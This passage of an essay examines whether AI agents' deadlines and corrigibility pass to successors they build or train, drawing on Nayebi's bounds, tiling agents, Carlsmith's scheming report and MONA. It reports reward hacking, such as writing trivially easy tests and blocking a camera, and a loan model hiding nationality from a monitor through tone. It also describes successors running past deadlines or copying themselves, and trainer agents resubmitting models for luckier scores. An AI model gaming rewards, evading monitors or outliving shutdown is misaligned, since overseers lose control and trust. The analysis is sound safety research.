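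Nayebi also allows for errors. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in the learned version of the total score, and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ the amount by which the assistant's plan falls short of the best possible score. A failure is any unapproved action, self-shutdown, lie or avoidable impact. In one round,

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le (\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})\left(\frac1{\Delta_1} + \frac1{\Delta_2} + \frac1{\Delta_3}\right),$$

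where the $\Delta$s are the margins by which waiting, truth and low impact beat their alternatives. In the example, the margins are 1, 3 and 1. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of failure is at most about 12%.

Over $T$ rounds the bound becomes

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + \frac{4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}\right) C_\Delta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t},$$

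where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $C_\Delta$ is the sum of $1/(\Delta_j - \varepsilon_0)$ over the three margins. With no errors, the chance of failure is zero for any number of rounds. Otherwise, the bound can grow very quickly, because a mistake in a heavily discounted later round barely lowers the agent's total score. If $\gamma$ is 1/20, the final sum is 1 for one round, 421 for three and 168,421 for five. Once the whole bound exceeds 1, it rules nothing out.

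The quantity $\varepsilon_0$ accounts for the possibility that a better choice now leads to worse scores later. It equals $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$. Every margin must exceed $\varepsilon_0$. Nayebi (2025) states in an extended version containing the proofs that, even in the best case, suitable weights can achieve this only when $\gamma$ is below 1/3.

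The ranking of the weights actually implies a stricter limit. The low-impact margin is less than $\alpha_4$, while $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$, because $\alpha_4$ is the smallest of the first four weights. The condition therefore requires

$$\alpha_4 > \frac{8\alpha_4\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma < \frac19 .$$

Such an agent gives the next round less than a ninth of the weight of the current one, so the theorem as stated covers only agents that are already very short-sighted. For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards, a common practice called reward clipping, but he doesn't work out whether the margins would still hold.

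Two further guarantees are weaker. Nayebi represents gradual loss of human control as a number from 0 to 1. If no failure occurs in ten rounds, his formula limits the chance that this number ever passes one half to 98.8%, which is too weak to be useful. He also gives a condition under which people end up no worse off than if they had shut the assistant down immediately. It requires the task to be worth at least $B$ in every safe round, but $B$ is also the most that any round can be worth. Every safe round must therefore be worth exactly $B$, and at that value the formula allows no error.

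The 2025 version calls the framework "implementable" and suggests ways to estimate each objective for current language models. The 2026 version describes the framework as a guide to what developers should estimate, not a ready-made solution for those models.

### Whether the theorem covers deadlines

None of the five objectives includes a stopping time, so a sub-agent that inherits them can run past midnight if nobody asks it to stop. The game lasts $T$ rounds, and the theorem doesn't cover anything after that.

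The deference objective could help indirectly. Starting a sub-agent is an action, so an optimal assistant proposes it and waits for a person's answer. The person can then refuse any sub-agent that has no midnight deadline. But the person has to do the checking, including judging whether the sub-agent might rent a server.

A designer could also add a deadline measure to Nayebi's low-impact objective, which already measures whether the assistant's objectives and weights remain unchanged. The new measure could equal 1 if everything the assistant has created will stop by its deadline, and 0 otherwise. Because the objective averages its $k$ measures, a violation that affects one of them lowers the score by only $\alpha_4/k$, and the third weight condition becomes $\alpha_4 > 2Bk\,\alpha_5$. The objective also penalises change in either direction, so if an overdue process would otherwise keep running,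 the assistant would lose as many points for stopping it as for creating one.

### Modified agents and finite tests

Inherited objectives don't protect against an attacker who overwrites them. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Like the server-renting example, the proof uses an agent that runs P and misbehaves only if P stops. He extends the result to checkers that can consult the records of proposed oversight methods, such as debates between AIs.

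Checking becomes feasible if it covers only a limited number of future steps. Nayebi's test runs many simulations of that length and estimates how often the agent violates the conditions. It adds random noise so that the result reveals little about private data. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the agent and its environment.

However, the test doesn't match Nayebi's definition of safety, which requires the probability of a violation to be zero. In his proof, the checker outputs "SAFE" whenever the estimated violation rate is below 25%, so an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would normally pass. Requiring no violations would be stricter, but even without noise, it would take 299 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. For a rate below one in a million, it would take about three million.

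A deadline suits this kind of test because the simulation has to run only slightly past midnight for the checker to list whatever is still running, provided it includes the outside companies that rent out servers. The length of the simulation is a practical problem, though. Nayebi has in mind tests of thousands of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, but a helper that handled a thousand tokens a minute would get through 1.44 million in a day.

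### Trusting a successor that relies on proofs

A capable creator might check its successors itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), using agents that take an action only after proving that it meets their goal. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the problem as how such an agent can trust the agents it creates to keep similar goals. An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors built like itself, generation after generation.

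The creator can't predict every action of a successor smarter than itself, so it needs a general argument that the successor's actions will meet the goal. The argument is that the successor acts only on what it has proved, and that whatever it proves is true.

Löb's theorem blocks this argument if both agents use the same axioms, $T$. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The theorem is

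$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi .$$

In words, if $T$ can prove that $\varphi$ is true if $T$ proves it, then $T$ can prove $\varphi$. If $T$ could prove this implication for every statement, it could prove it for $0 = 1$, and so would prove $0 = 1$. A creator with consistent axioms therefore can't prove that everything its successor proves from the same axioms is true.

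An agent can trust a successor whose axioms are weaker than its own. Let $T_1$ consist of $T_0$ plus the assumption that everything $T_0$ proves is true, and build $T_2$ and $T_3$ in the same way. An agent using $T_3$ can approve a successor using $T_2$, which can approve one using $T_1$, which can approve one using $T_0$. The agent using $T_0$ can't approve any successor by this method.

This resembles giving each successor one hour less than its creator, since both chains end after a fixed number of generations. But the axioms get weaker while the running time needn't change, so an agent using $T_0$ could run for a thousand years and be faster and better informed than its creator. Designers would choose a shortening rule for safety, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated the weakening as a problem to solve. Jilk argues that the solutions they and others proposed always limit what the agent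 or its successors can do.

The creator could avoid the weakening by checking only that its successor has the same proof requirement, without proving that the successor's conclusions are true. The chain could then continue indefinitely, but no descendant could adopt a better logic. Jilk's shared governor similarly fixes every descendant's inputs and outputs.

A deadline removes the obstacle in principle, because a helper that must stop at midnight has time to find proofs only up to some length. For any particular statement and maximum length, $T$ can prove that if the statement has a proof within that length, then it is true, because a creator could check every string up to that length. But with 50 symbols, there are about $10^{170}$ strings of length 100, so checking them by brute force is infeasible.

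The creator can confirm that its helper will stop by verifying the helper's timer, without trusting the helper's reasoning. Löb's theorem matters when the creator relies on the helper's own proofs, such as a proof that an action will leave nothing running elsewhere.

The obstacle also depends on requiring proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties, but the paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

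Coding agents that modify themselves already choose successors without proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes systems that grow a tree of modified versions and favour those with higher scores on programming tests. The paper reports a mismatch between an agent's own score and its potential for further self-improvement. A test of whether a successor meets its deadline could have the same weakness, because a successor that always stops on time might still write descendants that don't.

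## Successors that are trained rather than written

A trading script's stopping rule is somewhere in its text, so a checker can at least look for it. But an agent can also produce a successor by training one. It gathers examples or builds a simulator, chooses a reward, and runs a learning algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model scores well. No weight is labelled as the time horizon, so a checker can't look for it by reading the weights as they would read a script.

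The runtime described earlier can still kill a trained successor's process at midnight, so the rule keeps its main means of enforcement. But nobody can check the companion requirement, that a successor's horizon of concern be no later than its creator's, by comparing two dates as they could for written agents. A trained successor has no written date, and neither does its creator if that is also a trained model. Killing the process also accomplishes less than it does for a written agent, because the trained model remains as a file.

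### Episode length, discount factor and goal

Suppose the bank-balance agent spends its morning training a model to trade in a second market. It simulates thousands of trading days and scores the model on each day's balance at midnight. Each episode lasts one day, and the discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards within that day count. The goal the model learns to pursue determines what it does with opportunities it never met in training.

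The agent sets the episode length and γ directly, but both belong to the training procedure, not the finished model. A model whose goal is a high balance tonight and one whose goal is a high balance on every future date would make the same trades on a simulated day with no tomorrow. Their trades would differ only if tonight's balance conflicted with a later one, and the simulator contains no such conflict. The daily scores therefore don't favor the first model over the second.

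Setting γ to zero doesn't guarantee a short time horizon either. *MONA* points out that developers train language models to predict only the next small piece of text, yet the models still produce coherent paragraphs. Some of Krueger and colleagues' simple agents, described earlier, kept cooperating with their future selves even though their training ignored all future reward.

Short-horizon training can even require long-range thinking, as the earlier bond trader example suggests. A model that has learned to forecast decades of interest payments to estimate a bond's price tonight can use that ability for any goal it has, including one that extends beyond tonight.

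### Why a learned goal may have no end date

In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether AIs might behave well in training in order to gain power later, and where long-term goals might come from. Training adjusts a model's weights using gradients, which measure how small changes to the weights would change the reward. Carlsmith defines the episode as the period of calendar time whose events can affect those gradients, and a "beyond-episode goal" as a concern for anything after that period.

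Carlsmith's basic argument for expecting such goals is that goals don't have time limits by default. If developers train a model to solve maths problems in five minutes each, "solve the problem I've been given" is a natural goal for it to learn. Nothing in that goal makes the model indifferent to whether someone solves the problem in the sixth minute. Developers would have to do extra work to make it indifferent, and he doubts they know how. A model trained to collect gold coins may also learn to want coins "over all time" before it knows that other episodes exist, because that goal scores just as well.

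Even if a model learns a limit, the limit may not be in hours. Training can pause and restart, simulators run at different speeds, and users take a long time to reply. Carlsmith therefore suspects that a model will measure its budget in something closer to its own activity, such as simulated steps or pieces of text. A successor could learn to finish an errand within 100 clicks, for example, but 100 clicks might take a minute or a week, so it would not have inherited a calendar deadline from its creator. He thinks measuring a budget this way makes beyond-episode goals more likely, since a within-episode goal has to stay within a period of calendar time.

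Carlsmith also gives the main counterargument, which is that the gradients, by definition, never directly push a model to care about anything after the episode, and they penalise that concern whenever it lowers the model's reward. If the maths model spends its five minutes writing an open letter urging humanity to solve the problem within a century, it gets no reward, and training makes such letters rarer. Trainers can also create these conflicts deliberately, by offering the gold-coin model fewer coins now in exchange for more later and adjusting its weights whenever it accepts.

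This remedy works best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that does understand, and wants coins over all time, may refuse the offer to keep its goal intact. Training might then favour long-term goals, because a model that plays along for the sake of the future scores well. Carlsmith isn't sure that training could produce such goals, since it changes weights in small steps and each step has to improve the score. He compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend the near future with his family. It is hard to see which tiny change to the man's brain would make him plan for the distant future.

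The counterargument is strong for the open letter but much weaker for a forgotten helper. Training penalises concern for the future only when it uses up something the model needed during the episode. A trading model loses nothing by leaving a script running at midnight, and by the indifference argument discussed earlier, it would lose points by adding the limit. Daily scores would therefore reduce the most wasteful long-term planning but not the behaviour that the inheritance rule is meant to prevent.

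Some learned goals have a limited time horizon without an explicit time limit. Carlsmith's example is a model whose goal is to answer a user honestly, regardless of what the answer then causes. A creator could aim for goals like this, which concern a property of the present action, but most reasons for building a successor concern results.

### Long episodes, and long-term goals from short ones

Limiting the length of training episodes is an obvious way to apply the inheritance rule to trained successors, but Carlsmith's discussion shows why it would achieve little. Under this limit, if the creator's own training episodes lasted a day, its successors' episodes could last no longer than a day.

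Carlsmith separates two ways in which developers might train a model for long-term work. One is to lengthen the episode, perhaps to a month, so that an action's consequences a month later affect the gradients. This still puts no direct pressure on the model to care about anything after that month, so the counterargument applies just as it did to five-minute episodes. But Carlsmith thinks beyond-episode goals become somewhat more likely, because the model gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and learns more about them, and a long-term goal could build on both. He also has a vague intuition, which he admits he can't justify, that a model trained to care about a whole month is more likely to go on to care about the indefinite future.

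In the other, developers keep the episodes short and try to teach a long-term goal anyway. A company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year for each training score, but it can let the model act for an hour, judge whether that work will probably raise next year's profit, and reward it accordingly. If this works as intended, the model learns a goal that extends far beyond its episode, but it may instead learn only to impress the judges. The judges' foresight, rather than the episode's length, limits how far ahead the model learns to plan.

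Judgement of this kind is also imprecise. The company may be able to tell that a plan will probably succeed in three years, but not that it will also do widespread harm. Training on the actual results after three years would distinguish that plan from one that succeeds without the harm, but judges may reward both.

A creator with a midnight deadline can easily satisfy a rule about episode length, but the rule does little to limit the successor's time horizon. The bank-balance agent could train a successor in one afternoon, using five-minute episodes, and produce a model whose concern extends for decades. It might accidentally do this by using a judge that favours "sound long-term investments".

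Developers often want models to care about the future, too. Carlsmith observes that a developer training a model to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for ten years. A model that cared about nothing after the conversation would have no objection of its own to helping. Strictly limiting how far ahead a successor cares would therefore remove some of the concern that safety training tries to create.

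Carlsmith's alternative is to keep the model's concern short and let people supply the foresight. His example is a person who wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year and repeatedly asks an AI for the next step. The AI cares only about the immediate reward for each suggestion. If the person can recognise a good step, even without being able to think of one, the suggestions together can achieve a goal that neither could have reached alone. He accepts the worry that someone could fairly easily turn such an AI into a dangerous long-term planner. A written loop that keeps asking the model for the next step and automatically carries out each answer would be a successor of this type, and it could run for years even if its trained part cared only about the immediate reward.

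### What MONA's experiments measured

*MONA*, whose full name is "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", turns the idea of short-sighted training with outside foresight into a method. Its purpose is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent sets up an undesired way of scoring highly in one step and exploits it in a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a way of acting that maximises the present reward plus the expected total of discounted later rewards. MONA drops the later rewards, and an overseer's forecast takes their place:

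$$\text{score for action } a \text{ in state } s \;=\; r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a) .$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Training each step on this score alone is equivalent to setting γ to zero.

A theorem in the paper expresses MONA's intended effect. At each step, an agent trained in the ordinary way could score higher by controlling any later state or reward, while an agent trained with MONA could do so only by controlling the current state or rewards. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

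The researchers compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods in each setting. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass its own tests. A second model scored the tests for correctness but didn't check whether they covered the problem. Across ten training runs per method, ordinary training produced tests so easy that almost any code would pass. Ordinary training got a higher measured reward than MONA, but MONA's code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

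In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while income minus expenses did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers ran each method five times. Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than was possible without using nationality but almost never triggered the monitor. The model's performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application. In the published example, it described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

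The third setting was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in both boxes and collect two rewards. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the released data to confirm the original finding that ordinary training led to this exploit 91.5% of the time and MONA with a perfect overseer never did. Heath then tried overseers that had learned what to approve. In small pilot runs, the best of these also produced no exploits, but the agent did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time.

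David Lindner, one of MONA's researchers, agreed in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan that the method addresses bad behaviour that training reinforces. It doesn't address a model that starts out with a bad goal and is never rewarded for pursuing it. The MONA paper also warns that a model whose developers have given it a lasting "character" may pursue exploits that MONA never encouraged.

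The experiments give some evidence about behaviour over a one-step horizon, since the MONA agents could have made their second step easier and didn't learn to. But failing to learn a trick that earns no reward doesn't show that an agent would have no interest in the trick if it saw it. A model that writes thorough tests might care only about the score for its tests or about good software for the next fifty years, and the results would be the same. The learned horizon of concern remains untested, because none of the three settings offered the agent a benefit after its episode ended or a way to build anything that would outlast it.

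MONA also fits Carlsmith's description of using short episodes to teach long-term goals, since its approval reward reflects the overseer's judgement about the future. It removes one incentive for long-term scheming, but it may teach the model to value what its overseer values, which will usually include outcomes beyond the current step.

MONA prevents exploits that need several steps, but starting a successor can take only one, such as a command that starts a script that loops forever. Protection then depends on whether the overseer approves that command. Filan raised a case in which an AI sets up an opaque optimiser, such as a program or a corporation, and the overseer approves because it will evidently achieve its stated aim. The overseer can't foresee that it will do so by bad means. Filan suggested forbidding overseers to approve new optimisers, then doubted that people could recognise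 one, since even talking with friends is a little like making an optimiser. Lindner replied that the approval in this case would depend too directly on the outcome, and that designers have to avoid this, but he didn't think anyone had a general answer.

In an additional loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial run, in which a frozen model read the agent's summary and made the decision. The agent quickly learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model acted on it. Like a successor, the frozen model did its work after the agent's step was over. An overseer who scores a creator by simulating how well its successor performs might similarly encourage the creator to pass hidden information to the successor.

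### Teaching a model to stop

If training for a short horizon is unreliable, a creator could try to train the stopping behaviour directly by rewarding the model for being off at midnight. The problems below come from working through that proposal for the trading model.

The size of the reward is hard to choose. If the model can collect it at any time, and it exceeds what a day's trading earns, the model will switch off just after nine. If the reward is too small, the model will forgo it and keep trading whenever the market is good at midnight. The creator can give the reward only when the model stops at the right time, but then the model has to recognise that time.

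On an ordinary training day, the date changes, the market closes and the task ends at midnight, and a message may also tell the model to stop. A model that learned to stop when the market closes would score perfectly in training, but would keep trading past midnight on an exchange that never closes. Trainers can vary these conditions separately, but only the ones they think of.

A model that always stops at midnight during training is never trained on what to do after midnight, such as when somebody restores it from a backup at 00:07. Trainers can add episodes that begin at 00:07 and reward stopping immediately, which would help with that particular case.

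Training a model to leave nothing behind is harder than training it to stop, because the trainer has to check what is running after midnight and adjust the day's score. On Carlsmith's definition, this lengthens the episode, since events after midnight now affect the gradients. A trainer who checks at 00:05 is teaching the model to care about the first five minutes of the next day. A dormant job that starts running at 3 a.m. would pass that check, and to catch it the trainer would have to extend the model's concern to 3 a.m. Training a model to leave no long-lived successors therefore requires making it care to some extent about the period its horizon was supposed to exclude.

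A simpler plan is to give the model today's date as an input and reward it for stopping once its deadline has passed. But the model learns to respond to the date it is given, not to the actual time. If an old message, a wrong clock or a dishonest customer supplies a date before the deadline, even a perfectly trained model will carry on. The deadline may also fall in a year that never appeared in the training data, so the model's response would be extrapolated from other dates and could be wrong.

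The date input also controls only when the model stops and doesn't reveal what the model cares about. A model could start a helper with no time limit at 23:59, read "00:00" a minute later and switch itself off, exactly as it was trained to do. The runtime's timer is a more reliable way to control the stopping time, because it doesn't depend on what the model learned.

### Weights, copies and modified versions

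When the runtime kills a script, its file usually remains on the disk too. But a short script is seldom worth much, and anyone can read it to see what it would do. A trained model's file may hold the result of days of computing, and somebody can load it on another machine years later without repeating that work.

AI systems already pass on models in this form. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents trained other models. Each agent started a fresh session for every attempt. A memory file carried its notes between sessions, a shared forum kept snapshots of its code, and a separate evaluator loaded the weights it had produced. Under an inheritance rule that covered only running sessions, each session would count as properly ended, even though everything that mattered had passed to the next.

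The rule therefore needs a deadline for files. If an agent with deadline $D_0$ trains a model, no process may run the model's weights after $D_0$, and every stored copy must be deleted by then. This requires knowing where all the copies are. An alternative is to store the weights only in encrypted form and destroy the key at the deadline, which makes forgotten copies useless. This fails if anyone saved an unencrypted copy while the model was running.

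A strict deadline for files would remove most of the value of having an AI train anything, since people usually want to keep the result. A person could take responsibility for the model, as with the payroll program. But while an engineer can read a payroll program before approving it, nobody can determine a model's time horizon by reading its weights, so the engineer would have to rely on test results.

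Exact copies raise the fewest worries. Thornley points out that an exact copy of an agent keeps the agent's preferences, so an agent that doesn't resist shutdown won't create a successor that does simply by copying itself. This holds for whatever the weights determine, but it gives less assurance about deadlines, because a copy's clock, instructions and permissions come from outside the weights. If a copy wants a high balance "tonight", its deadline depends on when somebody starts it, as it does for the copy that counts 24 hours from its own start.

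The point also doesn't extend to modified versions. A creator could fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) or make the compressed and combined versions that Gwern mentioned in the debate about shutdown-seeking AIs. It could also train a new model that shares no weights with the old one to imitate its answers. Each of these might preserve the original's time horizon or change it, perhaps unintentionally. For example, fine-tuning a trading model to write better reports for long-term investors could plausibly lengthen its horizon.

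Just as the rule can count every running process separately, it can treat every new file as a new creation. If a model comes from several sources, its deadline should be no later than the earliest of theirs, or than the deadline of the agent that made it:

$$D_{\text{new file}} \le \min(D_{\text{maker}}, D_{\text{source 1}}, D_{\text{source 2}}, \ldots) .$$

A general-purpose model that a company publishes would be a source without a deadline, because no agent covered by the rule created it. An agent that fine-tunes the model would have to delete only its own version. This formula passes on a stopping date, but the horizon of concern has no equivalent formula because there is no number to put into it.

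### What is still running after midnight

Even rare failures of trained limits matter when an agent trains many successors. Suppose training gives 99% of successors a working limit, and the bank-balance agent trains 100 of them separately. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 stop is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, the same as for the hundred links in the line of descent described earlier.

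On average, one of them continues past the deadline. At six in the evening, an inspector who picks a successor at random has a 1% chance of picking a faulty one. If the limit is the only thing that can stop them, every successor still running at five past midnight is faulty, because the deadline has stopped the 99% that worked.

Better training improves the odds slowly. If one successor in 1,000 fails to stop, the chance that all 100 successors stop is about 90%, and the failure rate has to fall to one in 10,000 before that chance reaches 99%. Testing also helps. A test that catches nine out of ten faulty successors reduces the failure rate from 1% to about 0.1%, but the faulty successors that remain have already passed the test, so repeating it may reveal nothing.

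The failures needn't be independent. If the agent trains one model and starts 100 copies, they all have the same weights. If they also face the same conditions, there is a 99% chance that all of them stop and a 1% chance that none does. The average number of survivors is still one, but the bad outcome is now 100 survivors at once. But the firm can also learn about all the copies from a single good test.

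One failure can grow if the surviving models copy themselves. If a survivor copies itself once a day, and each copy does the same, there will be 1,024 models after ten days. None of them will have the limit, because they are exact copies of a model that lacked it. A firm that regularly replaces its weakest agents with copies of the strongest, as described earlier, could also end up selecting models without the limit, because a model that trades all night has an advantage over those that stop.

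A timer outside the model is the natural safeguard. If the trained limit fails in 1% of cases and the timer independently misses 1% of processes, both fail in one case in 10,000. But the timer can't stop a successor on a server that the runtime can't reach, which leaves only the trained limit.

### AI systems that train other AI systems

Trained successors are a practical concern because AI systems already help develop models. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published measurements of how much of its own AI research and development its Claude models perform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, or "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did 26% of the measured work at that level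 in August, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic recorded no area in which Claude was fully autonomous, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* stressed that the company doesn't claim Claude can build its successor independently. The index covers research and engineering in general, so it doesn't show how often an agent trains a model or what properties the agent tries to give that model.

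Chen and colleagues asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten undesirable behaviours in small open models. Five agents at a time worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor. For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

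In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet could control only the training examples. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and produced a model that scored 65% on a broad test of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. An AI can therefore move a stronger model a long way towards a specified property if someone can measure that property.

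The ten behaviours included deception, flattery, exploiting flaws in a reward and revealing private information, but none was about a model's horizon of concern. The closest was power seeking, which the researchers defined as taking covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage. Power seeking doesn't show how long a model's horizon is, because a model that cares about the next century could avoid such actions and one that cares only about tonight could take them. MONA and Heath's follow-up didn't measure the learned horizon either.

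The difficulties Chen and colleagues expect suggest why time horizon would be a hard target. Their agents improve a model by repeatedly raising its score on established tests, so they can't work on a problem that has no test. A test of time horizon would have to put a model in situations where its short-term and long-term interests conflict, and be convincing enough that the model doesn't recognise it as a test. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only during work that lasts for days, but their method relies on quick attempts. A model that behaves well for thirty minutes may not yet have had any reason to prepare for the following week.

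The trainer is another source of error. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that their agents proposed. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. This is mild cheating, but an agent that had to certify its successor's time limit could similarly rerun the test until the successor passed.

Honest trainers can fail too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which each generation of agents works out how to align the next. It argues that even if no agent sabotages the work, the research may look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone confident in a successor that isn't aligned. This could easily happen with time horizons, since a flawed test would give a high score and no trouble would be visible until after the deadline.

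Chen and colleagues also do not know whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. An inherited limit would have to survive such training, because each generation may retrain the model it receives. Even if a creator gave its successor a short horizon and confirmed it with a good test, the successor's first ordinary training run could remove it.
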